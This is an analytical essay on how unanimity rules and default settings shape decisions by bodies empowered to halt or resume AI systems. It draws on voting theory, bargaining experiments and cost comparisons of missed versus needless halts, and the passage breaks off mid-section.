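# Unanimity rules and the default when halting or resuming AI systems

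## How a unanimity rule leaves the decision to the default

A unanimity rule lets a group act only when every member votes for the proposal. If even one member votes no, the group makes no decision and the default, which is whatever applies without a decision, stays in place. Governments use unanimity rules, or similar ones, in trade, taxation and foreign policy, mostly because each wants to be sure the others cannot bind it against its will.

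Any halt body could also adopt the rule. A halt body is a group of parties (states, companies or overseers) with authority to stop and restart AI training or deployment. A halt may cover a single training run (the long computation that produces a model), a model already in use, or a whole class of systems, such as every model above a certain size. Under a run default, the system keeps running unless the body decides to stop it. Under a pause default, it stays stopped unless the body decides to let it run.

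Suppose five parties vote on whether an AI system should be paused or running, and each votes for the outcome it wants. If the system runs by default, the motion is to pause it. If it is paused by default, the motion is to restart it. Either motion needs all five votes to pass.

| Parties that want a pause | Result with a run default | Result with a pause default |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Runs | Runs |
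| 1 | Runs | Stopped |
| 2 | Runs | Stopped |
| 3 | Runs | Stopped |
| 4 | Runs | Stopped |
| 5 | Stopped | Stopped |

The two columns agree only in the top and bottom rows. Suppose four parties want a pause and one does not. If the default is to run, the system keeps running, because the pause motion falls one vote short. If the default is to pause, the system stays stopped, because the restart motion has only one vote. Five parties can divide in 32 ways, counting who is on which side, and the default decides the outcome in the 30 that are not unanimous.

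### Unanimity, consensus and holdouts

Unanimity in this strict sense requires every party to vote for the decision. Consensus requires only that no party present formally objects. The standard wording comes from the founding agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which counts a proposal as adopted by consensus unless a member "present at the meeting when the decision is taken" formally objects. Boklan and Bahri, in *The WTO's Collapsing Judicial and Legislative Wings*, describe consensus as endorsement through non-objection and unanimity as explicit acceptance.

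The difference shows when parties abstain or stay at home. Say three of the five vote to pause a system, one abstains and one is absent. Under unanimity the pause fails, since only three parties have voted for it. Under consensus it passes, since nobody in the room objected. Consensus therefore makes change somewhat easier, in whichever direction change happens to lie. With a run default, a silent party helps those who want a halt, and with a pause default it helps those who want a restart. An opponent also has to turn up and object in front of the others, which may discourage casual vetoes. (Reverse consensus is a different device, under which a measure goes ahead unless every party agrees to stop it.)

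Any of the WTO's 166 members can block a decision by objecting, though the founders expected members to do so only when a vital national interest was at stake (Van den Bossche, 2025, *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*). The agreement allows a vote when consensus fails, but members have hardly ever held one in thirty years. Van den Bossche attributes this to the value they place on consensus, which gives small countries an equal voice, at least in theory, and makes compliance more likely.

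A party that withholds the agreement the others need is a holdout, whatever its reason. It may think the proposal is a mistake, or it may want a concession on something else. In February 2024, 126 WTO members asked the organisation to add an agreement on investment to its rules. India refused, although the agreement would have bound only the members that joined it. India had long objected to taking up new subjects while older ones from the Doha round of trade talks remained unsettled. A refusal of this kind counts the same as one based on a well-founded objection to the text. Likewise, in a body that votes on halting AI systems, a party with good evidence that a system is safe and a party that merely profits from it would cast the same blocking vote.

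### A bias in the rule and a bias in people

"Status quo bias" can mean two different things, and arguments about voting rules often confuse them. It can describe the rule itself, under which changing the default takes five votes and keeping it takes one. It can also describe people, who often prefer an existing state simply because it exists and tend to feel a loss more sharply than a gain of the same size (loss aversion). The table above would be the same even if none of the five parties had any attachment to the existing state.

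In Gould and Rablen's model (*Are World Leaders Loss Averse?*, 2018), each of N countries favours a proposal with probability p, independently of the others, so under unanimity the proposal passes with probability p to the power N. If each of five parties independently has an 80 per cent chance of wanting a pause, all five want one only about 33 per cent of the time. If the default is to keep the system running, it keeps running the other 67 per cent of the time, even if no party has a psychological bias towards the default.

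Psychology may still explain why people write such rules. Gould and Rablen distinguish the power to start things from the power to prevent them, and argue that loss-averse leaders will design rules that give too much power to prevent. They test this on the voting rule that European Union leaders agreed in 2007 for the Council of Ministers. Under that rule, a proposal passes if 55 per cent of member states, representing 65 per cent of the population, support it, or if no more than three states oppose it. Their model produces this rule as the outcome of bargaining only if leaders weigh losses 4.4 times as heavily as gains, whereas most estimates for ordinary people centre on about 2. The higher figure may not reflect loss aversion alone. In their equations the weight on losses multiplies the size of the loss, so a leader who expected bad proposals to do more harm than good ones do good would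 choose a similar rule without being loss averse. A halt body's preference for one default over the other might likewise rest on an estimate of the damage each kind of error would do.

### Why anyone accepts the rule

The best-known account of when unanimity is worth having comes from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they imagine a person who must choose a voting rule before knowing which side of later votes he or she will be on. This person expects two kinds of cost. External costs are the harm that other people's actions will do to the person, including group decisions against the person's interests. Decision costs are the time, effort and bargaining needed to reach agreement.

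A voting rule requires n of a group's N members to agree. External costs C(n) fall as n rises and reach zero at N, because nobody willingly votes for his own injury. Decision costs D(n) rise with n, and very steeply near N, because a group that needs everyone cannot turn to someone else when one member asks for too much. Each voter then has "a monopoly of an essential resource", namely consent. The rational choice is the n that minimizes C(n) + D(n). In an invented example, a member of a five-party group expects external costs of 20, 12, 6, 2 and 0 as the required votes go from one to five, and decision costs of 1, 2, 4, 9 and 25. The totals are 21, 14, 10, 11 and 25, so this member would choose a rule of three votes and would like unanimity least.

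Buchanan and Tullock count "the opportunity costs of bargains that are never made" among the decision costs. Suppose four parties want to stop a dangerous AI system, the fifth refuses, and the system does serious damage. In their scheme that damage is a decision cost, because it results from the failure to agree. Unanimity therefore reduces external costs to zero by definition, even if the members suffer serious harm.

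Miller and Vanberg tested the claim about bargaining on Oxford students in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*. Groups of three had to divide £20, and every round without agreement shrank the sum by a tenth. Some groups needed two votes to pass a division, while others needed all three. Standard theory predicts that the first offer passes immediately under either rule. Individual students rejected offers more often under unanimity, and the delays cost the groups more money, although the final shares were more equal. Nobody had anything to gain from the default, since each failed round shrank the sum, so a preference for the existing state cannot explain the rejections. A veto seems to make people bargain harder even when failure hurts them too.

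Buchanan and Tullock concede that a person may rationally insist on unanimity, or something close to it, when collective action could strip them of established property. In their example, a zoning board may need near-consensus among the neighbours before it changes the permitted use of a plot of land. A state whose companies own many of the systems that a halt body could stop is in a comparable position, and might well demand a veto as a condition of joining.

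Buchanan and Tullock argue in the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* that because each party can veto any change that would hurt it, a change that passes leaves no party worse off by its own estimate. Economists call a change that helps somebody and harms nobody a Pareto improvement, and Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe repeat the old description of unanimity as the incarnation of the Pareto criterion. The requirement is less restrictive than it sounds, because those who gain can compensate those who lose. If a factory chimney fouls the air, for example, the neighbours can pay a tax that covers the cost of cleaner equipment. Everyone can then vote yes, as long as clean air is worth more to the neighbours than the equipment costs.

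### The objection that the guarantee protects only those who like the default

In the chimney example, the neighbours pay the factory only because the chimney was already smoking when the bargaining began. If the law had made clean air the default, the factory would have had to buy the neighbours' consent. The guarantee protects each party only from losses relative to the default, so it does not help a party that the default already harms.

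The political scientist Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, turned this into a general argument. A government chooses a policy even when it does nothing. If one party wants a system running and another wants it stopped, one of them must live with an outcome it has rejected, whether or not the group acts. Decision by the consent of all is therefore "logically unattainable" whenever people disagree. Unanimity can offer only a right to refuse changes, and that right is worth most to people who are already comfortable. Rae gives the example of a person entitled to keep a twenty-seventh fur coat while somebody else's sick child goes unfed. The philosopher Brian Barry, whose *Political Argument* (1965) Rae cites for several criticisms, also pointed out that a party with a veto can use it to extract favours, so worthwhile projects may never happen.

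The objection applies to the row of the table in which four parties want a pause. If the default is to run, the guarantee protects one party from an unwelcome halt but leaves four exposed to a system they consider dangerous. If the default is to pause and the opinions are reversed, it protects one cautious party but leaves four without a system they think is safe.

Tullock's reply, *Comment on Rae's “The Limits of Consensual Decision”* (1975), draws in its notes on the economics of redistribution, including Hochman and Rodgers's *Pareto Optimal Redistribution* (1969). That literature concerns transfers to the poor that the rich would themselves support. Where such transfers are possible, a unanimity rule need not preserve a bad default. But they depend on the goodwill of the rich, which is missing in the hard cases.

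Tullock's book with Buchanan contains a better answer, which is to reserve unanimity for the choice of rules. *The Rule of Unanimity* allows that, because reaching decisions takes time and effort, people may all agree at the outset to make many later decisions by less than unanimity. A halt body could do the same, with a founding agreement that every party signs and an ordinary voting rule under which no single party can block a decision. This would answer much of the practical objection, but the parties would give up their veto over individual decisions.

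Other defenders deny that they are praising the status quo. Peter Boettke, writing for Liberty Matters (2013), treats Buchanan's status quo as a starting point for analysis with no normative weight. Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, accept that the challenge is serious, but reply that critics who deny that agreement makes a change legitimate need another standard of legitimacy. Buchanan asked what entitled him or his critics to impose their private values on everyone else.

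This defence seems much weaker for a halt body than for a constitution. A society arguing about its constitution has inherited a status quo and has to begin somewhere. The founders of a halt body write the default themselves, and a model that nobody has trained yet has no existing state to respect. The founders can also judge a default, at least partly, by the harm of leaving a dangerous system running or keeping a safe one stopped. They may disagree about how large those harms are, but evidence can narrow a disagreement about consequences.

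### Neutrality

The complaint can be stated formally using a theorem that the mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952. For a choice between two alternatives, simple majority rule is the only method that satisfies three conditions. Anonymity means it makes no difference which voter casts which vote. Positive responsiveness means that, when two alternatives tie, extra support for one of them breaks the tie in its favour. Neutrality means the method treats both alternatives alike, so that reversing the preferences reverses the group decision, as Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* puts it.

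A unanimity rule is not neutral. If the default is to run, and four of the five parties favour a pause while one opposes it, the system runs. If every party then changes its mind, so that four want the system to run and one wants a pause, a neutral rule would reverse the result and stop the system, but under unanimity it still runs. With a pause default, the system stays paused in both cases. Munger and Vanberg give a similar example with a two-thirds rule, under which two voters out of five can preserve the status quo, whichever option that is. If three votes out of five decided, and everyone voted, the two columns of the table would be identical and the default would never matter.

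Unanimity satisfies anonymity, because any of the five parties can block. Munger and Vanberg think critics have conflated two complaints, one about unequal treatment of the alternatives and another about unequal treatment of people. But if the same party always prefers the default, it wins every time, and its formal equality with the others does little to help them.

A decision rule doesn't have to be neutral. Criminal courts demand strong proof before they convict because convicting an innocent person seems worse than acquitting a guilty one, and few people consider this a defect. A halt body might have equally good reason to favor one outcome. But under May's condition, unanimity is not impartial between running a system and stopping it, even though it respects every party.

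### Three ways of setting a default

A founding agreement can fix the default in advance. It might provide that no training run above a certain size begins without the body's approval, which is a pause default, or that developers may proceed until the body objects, which is a run default. The default need not match the status quo. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed in 1896 that taxation should rest on consent, and in Rae's reconstruction of the scheme, public spending needs unanimous approval to continue as well as to increase. The default is therefore no spending, and one objector could end a programme that had run for years.

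More commonly, the default carries over from the last decision. Suppose all five parties agree in January to pause a running system, and by July one of them wants to restart it. If the January decision stands until the body changes it, the pause continues, because a restart would need all five votes. The January vote changed the default from running to paused, so any one party can now block a restart, just as any one party could have blocked the original pause.

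An expiry clause, which ends a measure on a set date unless the parties renew it, gives the opposite result in July. If the January pause lasts six months and renewal needs unanimity, the party that wants a restart can get one by withholding its vote. The pause then lapses and the default is again to run the system, against the wishes of the other four parties.

The body may have made no earlier decision about a new model that could carry over or expire. If the founding agreement sets no default for new systems, the developer goes ahead, which amounts to a run default. An agreement can also set different defaults, such as a pause default for new training runs and a run default for models already in use, but it then needs to define what counts as new. If a developer retrains a deployed model and the parties cannot agree whether the result is a new system, they will not know which default applies.

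## Comparing the costs of a missed halt and a needless halt

The founders of a halt body have to choose a default before anyone knows which systems will be dangerous. They risk either a missed halt, which leaves a dangerous system running, or a needless halt, which stops a safe system or keeps one stopped. Under unanimity, each default makes one of these mistakes rare and the other common, so the choice depends on how often each mistake would happen and how much damage it would do.

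### How often each default goes wrong

Suppose a system is either dangerous or safe, and n parties each examine it. Each party judges a dangerous system to be safe with probability m, and a safe system to be dangerous with probability f. Each party votes according to its judgment, and the parties' mistakes are independent.

With a run default, the body halts a dangerous system only if all n parties notice the danger, so it misses the halt with probability 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ. It halts a safe system only if all n parties raise a false alarm, which has probability fⁿ. With a pause default, a dangerous system runs only if all n parties overlook the danger, which has probability mⁿ. But a safe system stays stopped if even one party raises a false alarm, which has probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

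Take five parties, with m = 0.2 and f = 0.05. These values are only an illustration.

| Voting rule | Dangerous systems left running | Safe systems stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, run default | 67% | 0.00003% |
| Unanimity, pause default | 0.03% | 23% |
| Simple majority (three of five) | 5.8% | 0.12% |

To put a price on these errors, imagine 1,000 systems of which 20 (2 per cent) are dangerous. With a run default the body misses about 13.4 halts and orders practically no needless ones. With a pause default it misses practically none, but keeps about 222 safe systems stopped. Choosing the pause default therefore avoids 13.4 missed halts at the price of 222 needless ones, which is worth it if a missed halt costs more than about 16.5 times as much as a needless one. In general, if q is the share of systems that are dangerous, the pause default is cheaper when the cost of a missed halt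 divided by the cost of a needless halt exceeds

((1 − q) / q) × (1 − (1 − f)ⁿ − fⁿ) / (1 − (1 − m)ⁿ − mⁿ).

The break-even ratio depends heavily on q, the share of systems that are dangerous. It falls to about 3 if 10 per cent of systems are dangerous and rises to about 336 if one in a thousand is. The number of parties matters much less, because extra parties make each default more prone to the error it already tends to make (ten parties instead of five give a ratio of 22). The ratio also depends on which mistakes the parties tend to make. If they rarely overlooked dangers but often raised false alarms, with m = 0.05 and f = 0.2, it would be about 146.

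The last row of the table suggests that most of the error comes from unanimity itself. In the same 1,000 cases, a simple majority would miss about 1.2 halts and order about 1.1 needless ones. Unanimity with a pause default does better than majority rule only if a missed halt is more than about 190 times as bad as a needless one. Unanimity with a run default does better only if a needless halt is at least about 11 times as bad as a missed one. In the wide range between those two ratios, a body that can agree to decide by majority should do so.

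### The unilateralist's curse and its mirror image

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse groups in which any one member can take a step that affects everybody. Each member estimates the step's value with some random error and takes the step if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic member decides for the whole group. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single member wrongly takes the step about 16 per cent of the time, but at least one of five does so about 58 per cent of the time. This happens even though no member is selfish and their estimates are not too optimistic on average.

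A run default under unanimity creates the same problem, since one optimistic party is enough to keep a dangerous system running. The 67 per cent in the table comes from the same formula. Under a pause default, any one member can block something good. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse myth in which the goddess Hel will release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses. They treat it as the same problem "with merely the sign reversed". Under unanimity, the default determines whether the most optimistic or the most worried party decides, so the curse is not an argument for a pause default.

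Under their remedy, the principle of conformity, members become less willing to act alone or to block alone. They can pool their evidence, or each can consider how much to trust its own estimate if it were the most extreme in the group. In one of their examples, each of four members should act only if its estimate exceeds 1, rather than 0. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that agents who allow for their own fallibility largely avoid the problem. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support discouraging people who act alone, and notes that the original paper concedes this. It is unclear how far this history applies to AI, because the dangers that would justify a halt body have few precedents.

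### When the parties rely on the same evidence

The error rates above hold only if the parties make mistakes independently, which seems unlikely. Five governments judging a new model might all read the same test results, perhaps from the company that built it.

Suppose that in half of all cases the parties share one piece of evidence and are right or wrong together, while in the other half they judge separately as before. The run default now misses 44 per cent of needed halts and the pause default misses 10 per cent. Their rates of needless halts are 2.5 per cent and 14 per cent respectively. The default makes no difference when everyone votes alike, so sharing evidence shrinks the advantages of both defaults in the same proportion and the break-even ratio is still 16.5. But the pause default now lets through one dangerous system in ten, up from 3 in 10,000.

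Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* models the Sanhedrin, the capital court of Talmudic law, which had a rule that a unanimous vote to convict acquitted the accused. Dewan supposes that an outside power sometimes controls all the judges, who then vote to convict whether or not the accused is guilty. If such control is likely enough, a unanimous vote to convict is weaker evidence of guilt than a vote with one dissenter, because the dissent shows that the judges were free. Dewan describes this as an extreme case of the correlated voting that Ladha analysed in 1992.

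The same arithmetic applies to a vote on restarting an AI system. With five independent parties and the values above, five votes for "safe" are about 2,400 times as likely if the system is safe as if it is dangerous. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that something else, such as a flawed test or pressure from the developer, produces five "safe" votes whether or not the system is safe, that factor drops to about 8. A four-to-one vote among independent parties would be stronger evidence of safety, with a factor of about 32, yet a unanimity rule would keep the system stopped after that vote and restart it after the unanimous one. The value of a pause default therefore depends on how independent the parties' information is, and a body that adopts one has reason to pay for separate tests.

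### When the parties vote strategically

The model also assumes that each party votes for what it believes. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), the political economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that jurors who must reach a unanimous verdict would often vote against their own beliefs. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the other jurors vote to convict. A juror with doubts may reason that in that case eleven other people saw signs of guilt, and so vote to convict. If everyone reasons this way, unanimity produces more wrongful convictions as well as more wrongful acquittals. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) summarises this result and then disputes it.

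In the five-party example, suppose a missed halt is 100 times as bad as a needless one and 2 per cent of systems are dangerous. When the default is to run, the vote of a party that sees no danger matters only if the other four vote to halt. If those four have all seen a danger, the probability that the system is dangerous is above 99 per cent, so the fifth party should vote to halt too. But if parties vote to halt without having seen a danger, four votes to halt are weaker evidence of danger. In equilibrium, a party that sees no danger votes to halt about 76 per cent of the time. When the default is to pause, the equilibrium has a party that does see a danger still voting to restart about 25 per cent of the time.

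| Default under unanimity | Missed halts, voting on belief | Needless halts, voting on belief | Missed halts, voting strategically | Needless halts, voting strategically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 67% | 0.00003% | 22% | 27% |
| Pause | 0.03% | 23% | 1.1% | 17% |

Strategic voting leads the parties to vote against the default more often in both cases. With the two errors weighted this way, the pause default still has the lower loss. The change in the first row is more surprising, because the run default now stops over a quarter of safe systems, and its main attraction was that it almost never did so.

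Coughlan defends unanimity on the grounds that real jurors talk before they vote and that a divided jury leads to a mistrial rather than an acquittal. A halt body would probably resemble a jury in both respects, since its members could discuss a system at length and bring back a motion that had failed. In laboratory experiments, Goeree and Yariv (2011) found that discussion before the vote greatly reduces the effect of the voting rule. But honest discussion is harder to sustain when members disagree strongly about which mistake is worse, as they might well do in a halt body that includes both the home states of AI developers and states with no AI industry.

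### A vote against that does not block

One problem with unanimity is that a party with mild doubts can only agree to the proposal or block it. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, tested an alternative, majority rule with veto power. Each member can vote for the proposal, vote against it, or veto it. The proposal passes if more members vote for it than against it and nobody vetoes it.

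The experiment had 48 sessions at the University of Bonn, with 18 people in each. In every round, a computer secretly chose a blue jar or a red jar. The blue jar held 70 blue balls and 30 red ones, and the red jar held 70 red and 30 blue. Each person privately saw one ball from the chosen jar, and then groups of nine voted, without talking, on which jar it was. Red was the default answer. Everyone in a group earned 100 tokens if the group's answer was correct and 10 if it was wrong, so nobody had a reason to want the group to fail.

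In the second half of the sessions, groups voting by unanimity were wrong 38.3 per cent of the time, against 12.7 per cent for majority with veto and 12.3 per cent for simple majority. Nearly all the extra mistakes under unanimity were failures to leave the default. When Bouton and colleagues simulated groups from people's actual choices, unanimous groups that had drawn five blue balls and four red ones reached the right answer only 4 per cent of the time. People who saw a red ball blocked the blue answer 47 per cent of the time, which is between the 23 per cent predicted by the strategic model and the 100 per cent implied by voting on belief, the two assumptions in the table above. When people could vote red without blocking, they nearly always did, and only 2.3 per cent of those with a red ball used the veto.

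In a second version of the game, a red ball was a far more reliable signal. The blue jar now held 99 blue balls and the red jar only 30 red ones, so a single red ball among nine was enough to make red the better answer. Unanimity produced 10.0 per cent mistakes, majority with veto 13.3 and simple majority 29.3, though the difference between the first two could easily be chance. Some AI dangers may resemble this setting. If most evaluators would miss a dangerous capability, but one who finds it is almost certainly right, then one alarm should keep the system stopped, and it makes sense to require unanimity for a restart.

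The button labels also affected how often voters made mistakes. When Bouton and colleagues made "red" the veto and "abstain" the ordinary vote against, without changing the rule, mistakes in the first version of the game rose to 36.3 per cent, almost as many as under unanimity. They doubt that the labels would fool experienced diplomats, but a halt body could still make the ordinary "no" the obvious choice and require a party to take a separate, deliberate step to veto.

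*Get Rid of Unanimity*, a theoretical paper by Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, argues that majority with veto protects minorities as unanimity does and uses members' information at least as well as majority rule. A state joining a halt body would give up nothing by accepting this rule instead of unanimity. The rule does not remove the default, though. A party that profits from a system, or is holding out for a concession, can still use its veto. The gain over unanimity comes from parties that are merely unsure.

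### How the costs change with time

So far we have treated the harm from each mistake as fixed. In practice, it grows the longer a dangerous system runs or a needless halt lasts. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) distinguishes two dangers. The first comes from having a model of a given ability in the world, and it builds up month by month. A 1 per cent monthly chance of catastrophe becomes about 11 per cent over a year. The second comes from advancing to a stronger model, and it depends on how far ability advances, not how fast. A pause in training removes the danger of the next step but not the danger from models already in use. A body whose default covers only training may therefore count a halt as successful while the larger risk continues.

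A needless halt may do fairly little harm in its first months but a great deal later. Gan uses an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its nearest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan treats the end of that year as a deadline, after which further delay gives the rival the lead.

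The value of a halt also depends on what developers do during it. Gan compares a pause that sends all computing power to customers with one that moves it from capability research to safety research, and only the second builds protection against later models. In one scenario, a laboratory does safety research first and then follows its original development path, helped by a growing supply of chips. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of service. The inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. If it provides very little, a long halt brings large losses and few benefits even when the system is dangerous.

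A body can also vote again. Suppose the five parties reassess each system every month, make new, independent mistakes each time, and vote according to what they believe. With a pause default, only about 1 per cent of safe systems would still be stopped after three votes. With a run default, about 9 per cent of dangerous systems would still be running after six votes, and the rest would have run for up to five months before being halted. Repeated votes therefore correct needless halts with less harm than missed ones, provided that the parties really do reassess each system. A party that opposes a restart for reasons that new evidence cannot change will oppose it every month.

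### The case that a missed halt is worse

Supporters of a pause default usually argue from uncertainty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) do so in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will develop dangerous capabilities, so governments should set conservative limits and accept that some will prove too strict, because overshooting the safe level could be fatal. They count human extinction among the possible results of building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) too early.

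This is combined with an argument from option value, the value of keeping a choice open. People can start a stopped system later, but they cannot reverse an extinction. According to the draft, a long pause gives humanity time to be careful. Scher and colleagues (2026) also try to limit the harm from a needless halt. In the published version, they propose to stop dangerous advances while leaving people free to use current AI applications that are safe, so a mistaken halt would deprive people of future systems but not of those they use daily.

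If a missed halt could kill everyone, it is easily more than 16.5 times as bad as an ordinary needless halt. The same would be true of most multiples, which is both a strength and a weakness of the argument, because it seems to justify a pause however small the danger. The option also has value only if somebody eventually uses it. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, proposed that governments allow the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if developers can guarantee their safety, and never allow it if making them safe proves impossible. A pause under that standard might be permanent, and people would then lose everything that safe systems could have provided.

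### The case that a needless halt is worse

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the best-known recent argument that waiting does harm. It compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering risky surgery. Delay is dangerous too, because about 170,000 people die every day. Suppose people alive today have 40 more years on average, and a safe superintelligence would extend that to 1,400 by curing ageing and disease. If x is the chance that it kills everyone instead, launching it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or x is below about 97 per cent.

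These figures reverse the ratio between the two harms. A fatal launch takes 40 years of expected life from each person, while never launching a safe system takes 1,360, so a permanent needless halt is 34 times as bad as a missed one. Most halts would be shorter. With a constant yearly death rate of 1 in 40, a one-year needless halt takes about 34 years of expected life from each person, which makes a missed halt only about 1.2 times as bad. In the five-party example, the pause default would then lose less expected life only if more than about 22 per cent of such systems were fatal. If just 2 per cent were fatal, a needless halt would have to last less than about four weeks for the pause default to lose less.

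Few systems that come before a halt body would be close to curing ageing, however, and the benefits lost by halting an ordinary model are far smaller. Bostrom also counts only people who are already alive. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* states that it leaves out important factors, including the perspective of minimising existential risk. Bostrom showed in 2003 that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whose lives to count, which better testing cannot settle.

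Even the paper's own analysis sometimes favours delay, and the best delay can be several years when the initial risk is high and safety research makes steady progress. Under many assumptions, Bostrom favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. A halt body that followed this approach would let training continue by default and briefly pause release by default. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom rejects Bostrom's general direction and calls accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent".

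Another objection is that rivals may continue during a halt. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* (2026), the security researcher Muhammad Amir argues that a coordinated pause requires each state to slow down without being able to confirm that the others have. Amir notes that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC produced its own advanced chips after the US limited chip exports. If rivals would cause half the same harm anyway, a correct halt prevents only half the damage, and the break-even ratio in the example doubles from 16.5 to 33. PauseAI accepts the premise and concludes that the pause must be global. The objection is therefore strongest against a halt body that leaves out a major developer.

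Finally, critics fear halts that nobody can lift. A case from June 2026 gives some evidence on both sides. The US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for all its customers (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) attributed the order to a narrow method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and said the method had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The company supported a legal power to block unsafe releases, but argued that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new models. In the error model, f would then be close to 1, and with a pause default hardly anything would ever run. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and by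 its account the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

The halt did not last long. On 27 June, Constantin (2026) reported in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* a partial reopening that left Fable 5 restricted. By 1 July, less than three weeks after the order, the department had allowed both models to return, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. But a single department had imposed the halt and could lift it alone. Under a unanimity rule with a pause default, a restart would have had to wait until the most worried of five governments agreed.

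## How the default changes bargaining over a halt

A party may block a decision because it has misjudged the danger, as in the examples above, but it may also gain from blocking. It can demand concessions in return for its vote. Or it may refuse a halt it wants today because it doubts it could end the halt later. In both cases its behaviour depends on the default.

### The holdout's price

Suppose four of five parties each lose 10 if a dangerous system keeps running. The fifth earns a little from the system and would lose 2 from a halt. Under unanimity with a run default, the four cannot stop the system without the fifth. Together they would give up to 40 for its vote, and it should accept anything above 2. Splitting the difference would give it 21, more than ten times its loss from the halt.

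With a pause default, the system is already off and the same five parties have nothing to bargain over. The fifth party would gain 2 from a restart, but the other four would lose 10 each, so its gain is too small to compensate them for their votes.

When the default is a pause, a different party benefits from holding out. Suppose the system is safe, four parties would each gain 10 from running it, and the fifth would lose 2 because the system competes with its own. The fifth can ask for up to 40 in return for agreeing to a restart.

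| | Run default | Pause default |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous system: four parties lose 10 each if it runs, the fifth gains 2 | The fifth can charge up to 40 for a halt | The system stays off and nobody pays |
| Safe system: four parties gain 10 each if it runs, the fifth loses 2 | The system keeps running and nobody pays | The fifth can charge up to 40 for a restart |

The party that minds the default least has the most leverage, and its leverage grows with the other parties' fear. If the other four each expected to lose 100 from the dangerous system, the most the fifth party could demand for agreeing to a halt would rise to 400, although it would still lose only 2 from the halt. The fifth party has less leverage if the system endangers it too, because refusing would then harm it as well, but it can still bluff.

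If the parties can agree on compensation, the default in principle affects only who compensates whom, not whether the system runs. For example, if a halt would save four parties a total of 40 and the fifth would lose 2, the four could compensate the fifth and all would be better off. But they need something to offer, such as computing chips, money for safety research or support in an unrelated dispute, and they have to agree on the amount. This is harder with a second holdout. If a halt would save three parties 10 each and the other two would lose 2 each, the total gain of 30 still exceeds the total loss of 4. But if both holdouts insist on 20 each, they demand 40 in total, more than the other three would gain, and the system keeps running.

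A rule of four votes out of five would change both examples. With one holdout, the other four would halt the system, and the holdout would lose 2 without compensation. With two holdouts, the other three would need only one of their votes, so each holdout would have a reason to ask for less than the other.

### Pretending to like the default

The other four parties may not know that a halt costs the fifth only 2. The fifth could claim that the cost is 30, and voting against the halt would make that claim more believable.

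Piazolo and Vanberg (2024), in *Legislative bargaining with private information*, model this kind of bluff. A proposer wants to pass a reform and can offer money to two responders. She needs both votes under unanimity but only one under majority rule. Each responder privately knows whether he values the default a lot or a little. If the first offer fails, the talks may break down and leave everyone with the default. Otherwise the proposer makes one last offer. A responder who votes no in the first round appears to value the default highly. Under unanimity the proposer then has to offer him more, but under majority rule she can leave him out and buy the other responder's vote.

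A matching experimental plan in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record studies in advance, illustrates how strong the incentive can be. The group divides 100 points, and the default is worth either 10 or 45 points to each responder. Suppose the proposer offers 20 to a responder whose default is worth 10, and talks continue after five out of six refusals. If a refusal convinces her that his default is worth 45, she will offer 45 next. Refusing then brings him about 39 points on average, so he should turn down the 20 even though it is twice what the default is worth to him. Under majority rule, a responder whose default is worth 45 should accept as little as 10 if his vote is decisive, because after a refusal the proposer would probably leave him out and he could expect only about 7.5.

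In the laboratory, Piazolo and Vanberg (2025) found that responders under unanimity did have this incentive to signal by voting no, and that groups agreed less often than under majority rule. The results for majority rule only partly matched the theory.

The theory assumes that a reform is worth having even if both responders value the default highly, so every refusal that ends in breakdown is a waste. A halt body could not assume this, because some parties that voted against a halt would be right that the system was safe. The others could at least ask for evidence of what a halt would cost, such as a company's revenue from the system, to expose a bluff.

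### Tying one's own hands

A party can also increase the concessions needed to win its consent by making it hard for itself to accept less. A leader who has promised voters a concession will find it embarrassing to return without one. Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, give the example of the Turkish president's public statements when Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO, and mention similar tactics by Hungary in NATO and the EU.

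In their theoretical model, n parties divide a sum of money. Before each round, every party announces the smallest share it will accept. Each announcement binds with probability ρ, and otherwise the party finds an excuse to back down. A randomly selected party then proposes a division.

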